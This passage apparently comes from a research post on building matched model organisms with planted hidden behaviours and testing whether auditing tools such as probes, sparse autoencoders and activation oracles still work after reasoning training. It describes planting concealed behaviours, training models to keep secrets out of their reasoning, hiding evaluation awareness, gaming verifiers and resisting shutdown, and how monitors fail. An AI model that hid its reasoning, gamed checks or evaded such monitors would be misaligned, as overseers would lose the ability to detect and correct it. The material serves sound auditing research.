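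Models may differ in how often they show a behaviour before it is planted. Unmodified Olmo brought up submarines in 20.7% of replies to the military prompts, and unmodified Gemma did so in 15.2%. Reasoning and instruct models in the same family could easily start with different rates of flattery. Researchers should match the rate after planting, because that is what the auditor encounters, and also report the starting rates.

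Wang and colleagues provide a convenient dial for this. They blend the organism's weights with those of the model it came from:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(organism)

The behaviour has its full strength at q = 1 and is gone at q = 0. If the behaviour sits in an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed), q simply multiplies the adapter's contribution. Researchers could plant the behaviour slightly too strongly in every family member, then lower q in each until all of them show it at the same rate.

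The behaviour does not weaken linearly as q falls. In one of Wang and colleagues' organisms, which recommends aggressive treatment to young patients, the behaviour held steady down to q = 0.8 and fell below their threshold only at 0.6 or lower. Blending also shrinks the change in the weights, which could itself make the planted behaviour harder to detect with a white-box tool, so the results should report q. If the instruct organism needs q = 0.9 and the reasoning one needs 0.5, their behaviour matches, but the planting may be easier to detect in one than in the other.

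### When planting damages the model

An organism can show its behaviour at the right rate and still be a poor model in other ways. Wang and colleagues propose checking that it keeps the original model's knowledge and chat quality, and that its writing and activations still look natural. To test whether its chain of thought looks natural, they give a judge model worked mathematics problems from the organism and the original and ask which model wrote each. The organism scores 100% if the judge is right only half the time, as it would be by guessing.

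They applied these checks to the 80 organisms with hidden decision rules. As released, the organisms scored 85.7% of the original model's level on chat quality and 46.7% on naturalness. The naturalness score means that the judge identified the author about 77% of the time. Some organisms had learned to reply with only "yes" or "no", even when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who interviews such a model learns little, but this doesn't show that interviews don't work. Retraining with DPO repaired much of the damage.

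Researchers commonly mix in ordinary chat data when planting is too easy to spot. When Wang and colleagues tried this on their medical organisms, the chain of thought became less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning traces were bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model. Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing didn't reliably make organisms harder to read. In eight comparisons on Olmo, the activation oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and changed little in four.

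Damage from planting a behaviour affects audit scores. Wang and colleagues reran two of the white-box audits on 19 of the Olmo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better an organism did on a general knowledge test, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its planted behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76. If planting damages the reasoning model more than the instruct model, the damage could be mistaken for a transfer gap.

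Organisms also differ in how openly they reason about the behaviour, which may matter more than anything else for a black-box audit. In Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, openness correlated with black-box audit success at 0.79, although training covered only their answers. Some of that correlation probably reflects differences between the three biases, since auditors found the race bias far more often than the age bias. The result still shows that organisms can all give biased answers often enough to pass a strength test, yet differ greatly in how easily auditors find the bias.

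Researchers should measure this rate in every model in the family but shouldn't try to equalise it. If a reasoning model mentions its bias more often because it writes more, that is one of the effects of reasoning training the study is meant to detect.

A commenter on Arcadia Alignment's post questions whether existing organisms are badly damaged. The commenter points out that the drops in general knowledge were very small, and that a model trained to flatter people or write poetically can be expected to follow precise instructions less well. But the commenter agrees that organisms whose quirks are too conspicuous make weak tests for auditors.

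### Before, after or during reasoning training

Researchers can plant a behaviour at three points, and each answers a different question about audits:

| When | What training could erase | What could damage the reasoning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | Nothing, if planting comes last | Examples with no reasoning, or with another model's | Does the tool still work on a finished reasoning model? |
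| Before | The behaviour, partly or wholly | Little, if the reasoning training runs in full | Does reasoning training remove, bury or expose an existing behaviour? |
| During | The behaviour, if it costs reward | A flawed reward, or odd traces in the data | Can the tool find behaviours that reasoning training itself produces? |

**Planting the behaviour after reasoning training** needs the least training, because it starts from released models. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Olmo 3 7B Think on 5,000 examples per task to produce specific faults in its reasoning. One of the resulting models wrote its reasoning in a code, and another wrote out reasoning for an unrelated task before giving the right answer. They also trained a control on the same tasks with unaltered reasoning traces.

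The main decision is what to put between the question and the answer in the training examples. Leaving the reasoning empty is risky. According to a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, training all the weights of Qwen3 32B with empty reasoning destroyed its ability to reason, while training an adapter sometimes made the reasoning strange and sometimes did no harm.

Using another model's reasoning also has a drawback. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4B Qwen model to care about animal welfare or to resist being shut down. They made two versions of the training data by having either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model rewrite the same responses to bring out the reasons. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced a stronger behaviour but lowered the Qwen model's score on hard science questions more than its own rewrites did.

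Identical training examples can therefore affect the models in a family differently. AuditBench's transcripts come from Claude, and a reasoning model with its own reasoning style could lose more from imitating Claude than an instruct model would. It may be fairer to keep the prompts and the description of the behaviour the same, have each model write its own examples while instructed to behave that way, and then match the strength of the behaviour across models.

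Mixing in ordinary answers written by the model itself can also limit the harm. In a separate experiment on Qwen3 32B, de la Fuente and Conmy found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the planted behaviour. Adding such answers after the planting restored the accuracy but wore away the behaviour, and answers written by Claude didn't restore any accuracy. These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' advice against chat data, since the chat data they used wasn't written by the model itself.

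The training examples also determine how much a trace reveals. If they include thoughts like "I should flatter this user", an auditor who reads traces will succeed, and if they conceal the motive, that auditor will fail, so the researcher's choice of examples determines the result. A possible solution is to let the reasoning model write its own trace and train it only on the answer that follows. Training on answers can still change the reasoning indirectly, so the researcher needs to check the traces afterwards.

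Training against confession has the same difficulty. Teaching a reasoning model to keep a secret may mean teaching it to keep the secret out of its trace. A matched set should probably include organisms with and without this training, so readers can see how much the results depend on it.

One option is to plant the behaviour in a shared ancestor before running the rest of each model's recipe. This is closer to how a real model might acquire such a behaviour, but later training may remove it. De la Fuente and Conmy started from two released versions of Qwen3 32B that had learned, from a philosophy of impermanence, to misbehave less in tests of self-interested conduct. They trained both further on harmless examples that contained the model's own reasoning. At the worst point, the version originally trained only on example responses had lost 88% of the improvement, while the version first trained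 on documents explaining the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the experiments didn't include later reinforcement learning.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found an even more fragile behaviour. They trained a large base model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow a fair-trade charter when choosing crews for trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

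Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. With thinking off, a Gemma model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34% more often than a control after supervised examples, but only 8% more often after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. The reward did not favour abandoning the charter, since both motives led to the same choices. With thinking on, the documents initially had a moderate effect, which 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced slightly.

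In its traces, the model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose profit. An auditor who read those traces might report a commitment to the charter that no longer governs the model's choices. The large model whose behaviour had flipped also still endorsed the charter in conversation. Researchers who plant a behaviour early therefore have to measure its strength from what the model does, because the model can keep endorsing the behaviour after it stops acting that way.

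Losing the planted behaviour during reasoning training is a finding in itself, but it makes the audit scores harder to interpret. Suppose the behaviour falls from 80% to 40% and audit success falls too. Turning the instruct organism down to 40% with Wang and colleagues' dial and auditing it again would show how much of the drop in audit success comes from weaker behaviour. Giving another copy of the organism the same later training, but with the reasoning removed from the examples, would help show whether reasoning training erases more of the behaviour than ordinary training does.

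Planting the behaviour before reasoning training takes a lot of compute because that training has to be run again. Of the three families, only Olmo 3 comes with the data to repeat it in full. For the Gemma experiment, Baines and colleagues used a shortcut they call grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to the released instruct model. A researcher could add exactly the same changes to the instruct and reasoning versions of a family.

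Grafting still can't show how reasoning training would have affected the behaviour, because the behaviour wasn't present during that training. Grafting is also likely to work best where the siblings have stayed close to their base model. DeepSeek's distilled models are far from their base models, so the same change might have a different effect in them. The expression rates would still need to be matched after grafting.

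Some behaviours arise during reasoning training, as a result of the training itself. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained with RLVR that exploited weaknesses in the automatic checker instead of working out the rule the task asked for. The training signal could directly cause these shortcuts, which became more common on harder tasks and when models used more computation to answer. A researcher could leave a known flaw in the checker and then test whether an auditor discovers that the model exploits it.

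Planting the behaviour during RLVR is the most realistic way to make a model organism and the hardest to control. The model may never stumble on the flaw, leaving nothing to reinforce, and researchers can't set the flaw's strength in advance. The resulting organism also has no natural counterpart among instruct models trained without RLVR. A researcher could build one by training an instruct model to imitate the same cheating, but the two organisms would then have learned it differently. Szablewski and colleagues didn't test behaviours planted during RLVR, and they warn that these may look quite different inside a model from the ones they studied.

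Even researchers who want this kind of realism often settle for DPO. Anthropic's original auditing organism went through a reinforcement learning stage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, replaced that stage with DPO because open tools for reinforcement learning were limited. After DPO, their Llama model also exploited reward-model errors they had held out of the DPO stage, whereas a version trained with SFT didn't generalise to them. DPO therefore seems a reasonable way to plant a broad objective instead of a list of habits.

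Olmo 3 offers a practical compromise, since both its Instruct and Think versions have a DPO stage with published data. Researchers could train the same behaviour into both at that stage, using the integrated method from *The Model Organism Lottery*, and then run the rest of each recipe. Later RLVR might weaken the behaviour by different amounts in the two versions, so they would have to measure its strength again at the end.

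For a first study, it makes sense to plant behaviours after reasoning training, because this takes little compute and gives the most control over how strong they are. A smaller set planted before reasoning training would then show whether the results hold for behaviours that have been through it.

### A checklist for accepting an organism

No standard exists for admitting an organism to a matched set. The following thresholds are rules of thumb, based partly on what these studies achieved:

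1. **Strength.** The behaviour appears at the same rate in every family member, within about 5 points, on at least 400 unseen prompts. For behaviours below 20%, the match should be closer. The test uses the audit's own settings, including thinking mode and enough tokens to finish.
2. **Specificity.** The behaviour appears in no more than about 1% of replies to unrelated prompts, a limit that the organisms in Szablewski and colleagues' main results all met. A behaviour meant to be constant, such as flattery, is exempt.
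3. **Working reasoning.** A reasoning organism opens and closes its trace as reliably as the model it came from, and its traces are about as long.
4. **General ability.** Scores for knowledge, chat quality and reasoning stay within a few points of the unmodified model's, and the losses are similar across the family.
5. **No leaks.** A few thousand completions of neutral prompts contain no passages from the planting data.
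6. **Confession.** Direct questions produce confessions at similar rates in every member. For reasoning models, researchers count confessions in the trace separately from those in the answer.
7. **Openness.** Researchers record how often the reasoning cites the behaviour, without trying to equalise it.
8. **A paired control.** Each organism has a twin trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, as in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which built five such pairs on Qwen3 8B. Auditing the twin shows whether a tool detects the behaviour or merely detects fine-tuning.

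If an organism fails in one family member, researchers should drop that behaviour from all of them. Otherwise the audits of the instruct and reasoning models would cover different behaviours. Researchers should also publish the list of failures, because the behaviours hardest to plant in a reasoning model may also be the hardest to find there. If so, leaving them out would make the transfer gap look smaller than it is.

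## Do tools that read a model's activations still work after reasoning training?

Researchers have to fit a white-box tool to a particular model before an auditor can use it. Reasoning training then changes the model's weights and makes the model write long traces that may look nothing like the text used to fit the tool. Whether the tool still works depends partly on the kind of tool and, at least for linear probes, heavily on which token it reads.

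| Tool | What the auditor gets | What researchers fit it on | How reasoning training could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one property | A few hundred labelled examples | The property moves to another direction or a later token |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Millions of unlabelled tokens | New features are missing from the list, and old ones respond to different text |
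| Activation oracle | Answers in English | Questions and answers about activations | Reasoning traces differ from its training text |
| Jacobian lens | Words the activation pushes the model towards | The average effect of the later layers over many prompts | The later layers change, so the average is out of date |

### Probes that read the prompt

Tsatsos tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after distillation. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to the DeepSeek-R1 distillation and the developer's instruct model, both built from that base.

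The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that uses the same alarming words in both groups. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos averaged each model's activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, fitted a logistic regression at one layer, and always tested it on types of prompt it had not been trained on.

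The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Base model | Probe on the base | Reused on distilled | Refitted on distilled | Reused on instruct | Refitted on instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
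| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The reused probes' scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second benchmark that was not used to fit the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Refitting the probes would have raised their scores by 0.006 to 0.033 on the distilled models and by 0.010 to 0.027 on the instruct models, so distillation degraded these probes about as much as ordinary instruct training did.

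The reused probe may still perform slightly worse after reasoning training. It scored 0.028 lower on the Llama distillation than on its instruct sibling, and 0.023 lower on the 14B distillation than on its sibling. Tsatsos also warns that the published confidence intervals are too narrow, because the test rounds share most of their training data. Even the published interval for the 7B distillation includes a loss of up to 0.045.

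The same probes lost at most 0.002 on the SimpleRL-Zoo models, but those models had barely changed from their base models, so we can learn little from this about how reinforcement learning affects probes.

Probes like these are useful only if they detect more than a prompt's wording, so Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone for comparison. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous, it scored 0.640, while the base-model probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama probe beat the text classifier by only 0.03. Some of what survived distillation may therefore be a response to alarming language, and reasoning training is unlikely to change that response. A probe for a subtler property, such as an intention to deceive, might do worse.

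### How a probe survives rotation

Tsatsos also measured how far training had moved the "safety direction", which points from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees and instruct training by 17 to 34 degrees. Rotations of this size are not enough to ruin a probe, for simple geometric reasons.

A probe's score is w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. Only movement along w changes the score. Suppose w points along the base model's safety direction, and training rotates that direction by an angle θ but leaves the two groups of prompts as far apart as before. The distance between the groups along w is then multiplied by cos θ. At 31 degrees, cos θ is 0.86, so 86% of that distance remains. It would fall to zero only at 90 degrees.

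The cost in AUC is smaller still. If both groups form round clouds of equal spread, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refitted probe scores 0.923 on the 14B distillation, which corresponds to a d of 2.02. Multiplying by cos 31.2° gives 1.72, and so an AUC of 0.889. The rotation should cost the reused probe about 0.034.

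The reused probe actually scored 0.903. In all four families, it kept more of the separation on the distilled model (88% to 98%) than expected from the angle (82% to 86%). Part of the rotation probably went into directions that don't affect the score. The 14B model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and a probe responds to only one direction in that space. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it comes from only four families.

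The scores also held up because the distilled models separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their bases did, which offset most of the drop caused by the rotation. A distillation without that improvement would probably lower the scores slightly.

The rotation wasn't specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Larger angles also didn't mean larger losses, so to check whether a probe still works, an auditor should test it on labelled prompts instead of measuring angles. For example, Heidari and colleagues' evaluation-awareness directions in Olmo 3 had a similarity of 0.72 between the 7B base model and the later stages. That is an angle of 44 degrees, but by the same arithmetic a reused probe would still keep about 72% of its separation.

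A probe's threshold transfers to the distilled models less well than its ranking of prompts. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. At their default threshold, the base-model probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts. When applied to the distilled models with the same threshold, they wrongly flagged 38% to 68%. An auditor who reuses a probe should expect to set a new threshold.

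### Probes that read the answer

Tsatsos's probes read the prompt before the model had written anything, so the experiment shows nothing about activations during or after a reasoning trace.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that the user thinks the answer is D. A linear probe on the activation at the answer letter then predicted whether the hint had influenced the answer.

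The probe was scored by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of real cases that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the two classes. The probe scored 0.920 on answers written with thinking off and 0.775 on answers written with thinking on. Refitting it on thinking-mode answers raised the latter score to 0.894, which recovered 0.119 of the 0.145 lost. The best layer for the probe also changed, from 16 to 22.

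The weights are the same in both modes, so the drop comes from the trace, which changes the context in which the model answers.

The loss of 0.026 that remains after refitting may not mean the probe is worse, because F1 also falls when the cases to be detected become rarer. The probe classified 13.8% of answers as influenced by the hint with thinking off and about 7.5% with thinking on. A hypothetical probe that detects 90% of influenced answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would score 0.935 at the first rate and 0.912 at the second, a drop of 0.023 that is nearly as large as the remaining loss.

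Hong and colleagues also fitted a probe to the 8B Llama distillation, and it scored 0.858. They didn't try a probe from the instruct sibling on it, so this result tests whether the information is present in the activations, not whether a probe transfers between the models. The score excludes the roughly half of the distilled model's outputs that contained no answer letter.

A refitted probe's good score can be misleading when the probe reads a token after the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, points out that activations at the end of a chain of thought may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. Qwen3-8B's output, which includes the trace, discussed the hint in about two thirds of cases, so the refitted probe could partly be detecting those mentions. If it is, an auditor would learn as much by reading the trace. An auditor could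 check for this by training a classifier on the text alone, as Tsatsos did.

Probing earlier avoids this problem but can miss the model's decision. *Why2Speak* probed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning and at its end, and the decision became readable only late. An auditor should probe the prompt to learn what the model intended before it reasoned, and near the end of the reasoning to learn what it decided. Readers can't tell from a single "probe accuracy" for a reasoning model which of these was measured.

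### Do the two results conflict?

One study found that probes survive distillation almost unharmed, and the other found a large drop from merely switching thinking on. They are compatible, because almost everything about the two tests differs:

| | Tsatsos | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The weights | The text before the answer |
| Where the probe read | End of the prompt | Answer letter |
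| Property | Whether the request is harmful | Whether a hint influenced the answer |
| Measure | AUC, which needs no cutoff | Macro-F1, which depends on the cutoff |

The choice of measure alone could explain much of the difference. If thinking raises or lowers every score by a similar amount, macro-F1 drops while AUC stays the same. Tsatsos's probes showed signs of such a shift, since they flagged more harmless prompts after distillation although their AUC held up. Hong and colleagues don't report an AUC for the reused probe, so we can't tell how much of the 0.145 comes from a misplaced cutoff.

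The token position where a probe is applied probably matters as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes for a text's authorship at different positions in base and post-trained versions of six model families. At the tokens of the text, the probes changed little with post-training. At the final position, where the answer forms, probes transferred only partly between the versions. In the upper third of the network, the average separation between classes was at most 2.0, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.92. For Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text, the separation was close to zero, which is chance level.

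After post-training, refitted probes could still recover authorship at the final position, though less well on at least one set of texts in four of the six families. Post-training seems to leave the model's representation of its input largely intact but reorganise how the model uses it to answer. If reasoning training does the same, probes on the prompt are fairly safe to reuse, but probes on the answer need refitting even when no reasoning trace precedes it.

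Probes trained on reasoning traces appear to work on traces about new questions, so traces are not a problem for probes in general. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to predict which of four options the model would choose. It then tested them on a different, harder set of science questions. The DeepSeek-R1 probe was right 67.8% of the time and the GPT-OSS probe 50.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training the probes further on 19 of the new questions raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

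*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that a reasoning trace can even help probes detect lies. In one of its tests, a model has access to an answer key and then has to say whether it would have given the same answer without it. The researchers use probes to check whether that reply is a lie. Every probe had a higher AUC when the earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation than when the researchers removed it. This held for all the Nemotron-3 models (from NVIDIA) and for Kimi K3, though the difference was negligible for two kinds of probe on Kimi.

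### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can lose accuracy in more ways than a probe. In the standard form that Baek and Tegmark give, it computes

SAE(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x)

Each row of the encoder W_enc works like a small probe, scoring the activation x for one feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, which switches most features off, and the decoder W_dec adds up the directions of the remaining features to rebuild x. Training reduces the squared error between x and the rebuilt activation, with a penalty for using too many features.

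Rotation affects all of these small probes. Each feature has a built-in cutoff at zero, so a modest shift can turn it on for the wrong text or leave it off for the right text. Adjusting the threshold of a single probe is feasible, but recalibrating 65,000 features would be hard. Reasoning training may also create features that the autoencoder has no entry for, such as the features for doubting an earlier step that Baek and Tegmark found in distilled models. An auditor would then get a list of features that looks complete even though some are missing.

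The evidence on transfer comes from instruct models, and Tsatsos reviews two studies of them. In the first, an autoencoder trained on the Mistral-7B base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. In the same study, however, an autoencoder for the Gemma 2B base model rebuilt the chat model's activations poorly. In the second study, of pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, base-model autoencoders rebuilt the chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and their features became active in different patterns.

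The second finding is more worrying for an audit because an auditing agent like AuditBench's relies on each feature's label. A label written for the base model may be wrong for a model where the feature responds to something else, and good reconstruction doesn't rule this out.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders to the 7B Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They collected activations from one middle layer while the model solved mathematics problems, first with its usual reasoning trace and then with an empty reasoning block. They trained one autoencoder on 108 million tokens with thinking and another on 65 million without, each with 65,536 features.

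With thinking on, a single feature accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest token activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. With thinking off, the strongest activations on easy problems came from four features, the largest of which accounted for 37, but on hard problems a single feature again accounted for all 100. Among the 20 most active features in each mode, average activation was lower with thinking on (about 9.0 compared with 11.7) and peak activation was higher (about 75 compared with 60). Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking activates a stable set of specialised features and that answering directly activates a wider, more variable set.

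Auditors can't tell from this comparison whether one autoencoder works in both modes, because Cheng and colleagues never ran the thinking autoencoder on non-thinking text, or the reverse. The two autoencoders are also separate dictionaries, so feature 4416 in one has no connection with feature 4416 in the other. Cheng and colleagues trained them with different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, and either difference could produce different statistics from similar activations.

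A researcher could run that missing test with little compute by running each autoencoder on both kinds of text and comparing the reconstruction errors. Including the base model and the instruct sibling would separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the training. If an autoencoder trained on ordinary text reconstructed the distilled model's prompt activations well but its trace activations badly, auditors would know to train a new one on traces.

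### Activation oracles and the risk of refitting

An activation oracle is a retrained copy of the model under study. Researchers insert recorded activations into its early layers, ask something like "What is the model about to do?", and read the answer. This appeals to auditors who don't know what to look for, because they don't have to choose a property in advance.

The standard training recipe for activation oracles combines questions about prompts, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words before or after a piece of web text from the activations alone. Little of this resembles a reasoning trace. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the web text with the model's own chains of thought, which raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.274 on a benchmark adjusted so that chance is zero. Replacing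 the question set with questions about how a chain of thought continues raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. Training on reasoning therefore seems to help, but the benchmark was largely about reasoning, and Bauer and colleagues call the overall gain in capability marginal.

Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, which matters for any test of oracles on reasoning models. On a test for flattery in chains of thought, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, which is chance, but its AUC was 0.83 when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This is the cutoff problem again, and an auditor who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the tool had failed.

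The number of tokens the oracle reads also matters. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. Reasoning models spread their computation over long traces, so an auditor who still reads only a single token, as with instruct models, would get worse answers.

Even a correct answer from an oracle may add nothing to what an auditor could learn from the text, because the oracle can sometimes reconstruct nearby text from the activations and answer from that. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings an auditor could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

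Refitting an oracle is riskier than refitting a probe. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then compared three kinds of oracle on models that give hints about their word and whose extra training consisted only of this game:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word |
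|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% |

Training the oracle on activations from the model that held the secret word made it much worse at finding that word. Linear probes could still recover the word from inside the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva trace the failure to how the oracle turns its internal representations into an answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation while the correct answers were about other things. On models that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

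In a matched family, researchers should therefore refit an oracle on the clean reasoning model and only afterwards apply it to the reasoning organism. If they refit it on the organism itself, they may train it to miss the planted behaviour and then blame reasoning training for the failure. The 94% also shows that an oracle can still work after small later changes to its own model. Distillation is a far larger change than this fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that an oracle for a base model would work on that model's distilled version.

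### A test on unspoken evaluation awareness

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) put the three tools that can be aimed at a chosen concept through the same demanding test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add the symbol § to their answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then used further SFT and DPO to teach the model to keep the symbol but stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

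The symbol shows whether the model treated each conversation as a test, which is a label the researchers normally lack. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on a standard knowledge benchmark and 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. When the model was told in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts, so the symbol seems to depend on whether the model treats the conversation as a test and not just on the format of the question.

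Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates what an activation would make the model write. Researchers build it by measuring how a tiny change at one layer shifts the final layer, and averaging this over many prompts and token positions. The resulting matrix, J, approximates the effect of the layers in between. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a probability for every word. Donnelly and colleagues used the probability of words about evaluation as their score, and in some versions subtracted the probability of words about deployment.

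| Tool | Versions tried | Best median AUC over four sets of prompts | AUC on the hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 10 | 0.661 | 0.527 |
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 0.717 | 0.516 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.632 | 0.517 |

These results are poor, and they overstate how well the tools work, because each row shows the best-scoring version, chosen after the results were known. One of the four sets also has a giveaway, since the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. All three tools did best just before the reasoning began, and on two of the sets the probes fell to near chance later in the reasoning.

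The experiment can't show whether reasoning training defeats white-box tools. Qwen3.5-27B is itself a reasoning model, and the researchers fitted every tool on it before applying the tools to the organism made from it. Both models have therefore had reasoning training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. That would require comparing the organism with an instruct sibling that has the same planted symbol, and there isn't one.

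Several other explanations fit equally well. The later training may have moved the representation, since it changed the model considerably in other ways. For example, the organism's typical output on one reasoning benchmark fell from 2,445 tokens to about 490. Some of the tools may also have been measuring the wrong kind of awareness. The organism used the symbol on 72% of the prompts that its parent had described as test-like, but on only 11% of those where the parent had expressed suspicion that the user was testing it. A probe trained on suspicion about the user's motives would predict such a symbol poorly in any model.

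Steering with one of the probe directions also changed the behaviour, even though the probe could not predict it. On real users' messages, the probe's AUC just before the reasoning was 0.477, no better than chance. Yet adding the direction to the activations raised the share of answers with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9%. Auditors therefore have a reason to try steering even when the corresponding probe finds nothing.

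Isolating the effect of reasoning training would require a second model organism. Researchers could plant the same symbol in a matched pair, such as Olmo 3 Instruct and Think, fit the tools on each clean model, and compare the two sets of scores. They should first check that the tools work on the clean models. If a probe can't detect evaluation awareness in the model it was fitted on, its failure on the organism isn't evidence about whether it transfers.

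### Does size make probes less reliable?

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on four instruct versions of Gemma 3, a Google model family with a consistent architecture. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once told to be honest and once told to lie. The probes read the last token of the answer. Kumar then added a style to the instructions, such as talking like a pirate or being sarcastic.

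| Size | AUC in the original style | Average AUC in eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Model size makes no difference to probe performance on ordinary test data, but the largest model's probe falls to chance when the style changes. This looks like the size effect auditors fear. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite whatever the probe had learned to detect.

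Kumar fixed the collapse by retraining the probes with four of the styles included. On the other four, the retrained probes scored 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Kumar concludes that narrow training data, rather than model size, caused the collapse.

The choice of layer seems to have mattered more than the training data. In the second experiment, Kumar read the 27B model at layer 34 instead of layer 27. There, the original probe, trained without the extra styles, already averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles. Changing the layer therefore accounts for roughly 0.43 of the improvement, and the broader data for about 0.07. Probes at both layers had looked nearly perfect on ordinary data, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer would have had no warning. Comparisons between sizes, or between an instruct and a reasoning model, should therefore report results from several layers.

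It's also unclear to what extent these probes detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions, and at the two sizes where Kumar checked, the probes scored those examples just as highly as real lies. They seem to detect the instruction to deceive. The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar trained probes on instructed lies, role-play and statements that contradict the model's beliefs, and tested each on the other two kinds. AUC averaged 0.53 at 1B, 0.55 at 4B, 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B across these six tests. At any of these sizes, such a probe would be little help to an auditor looking for an unknown form of deception.

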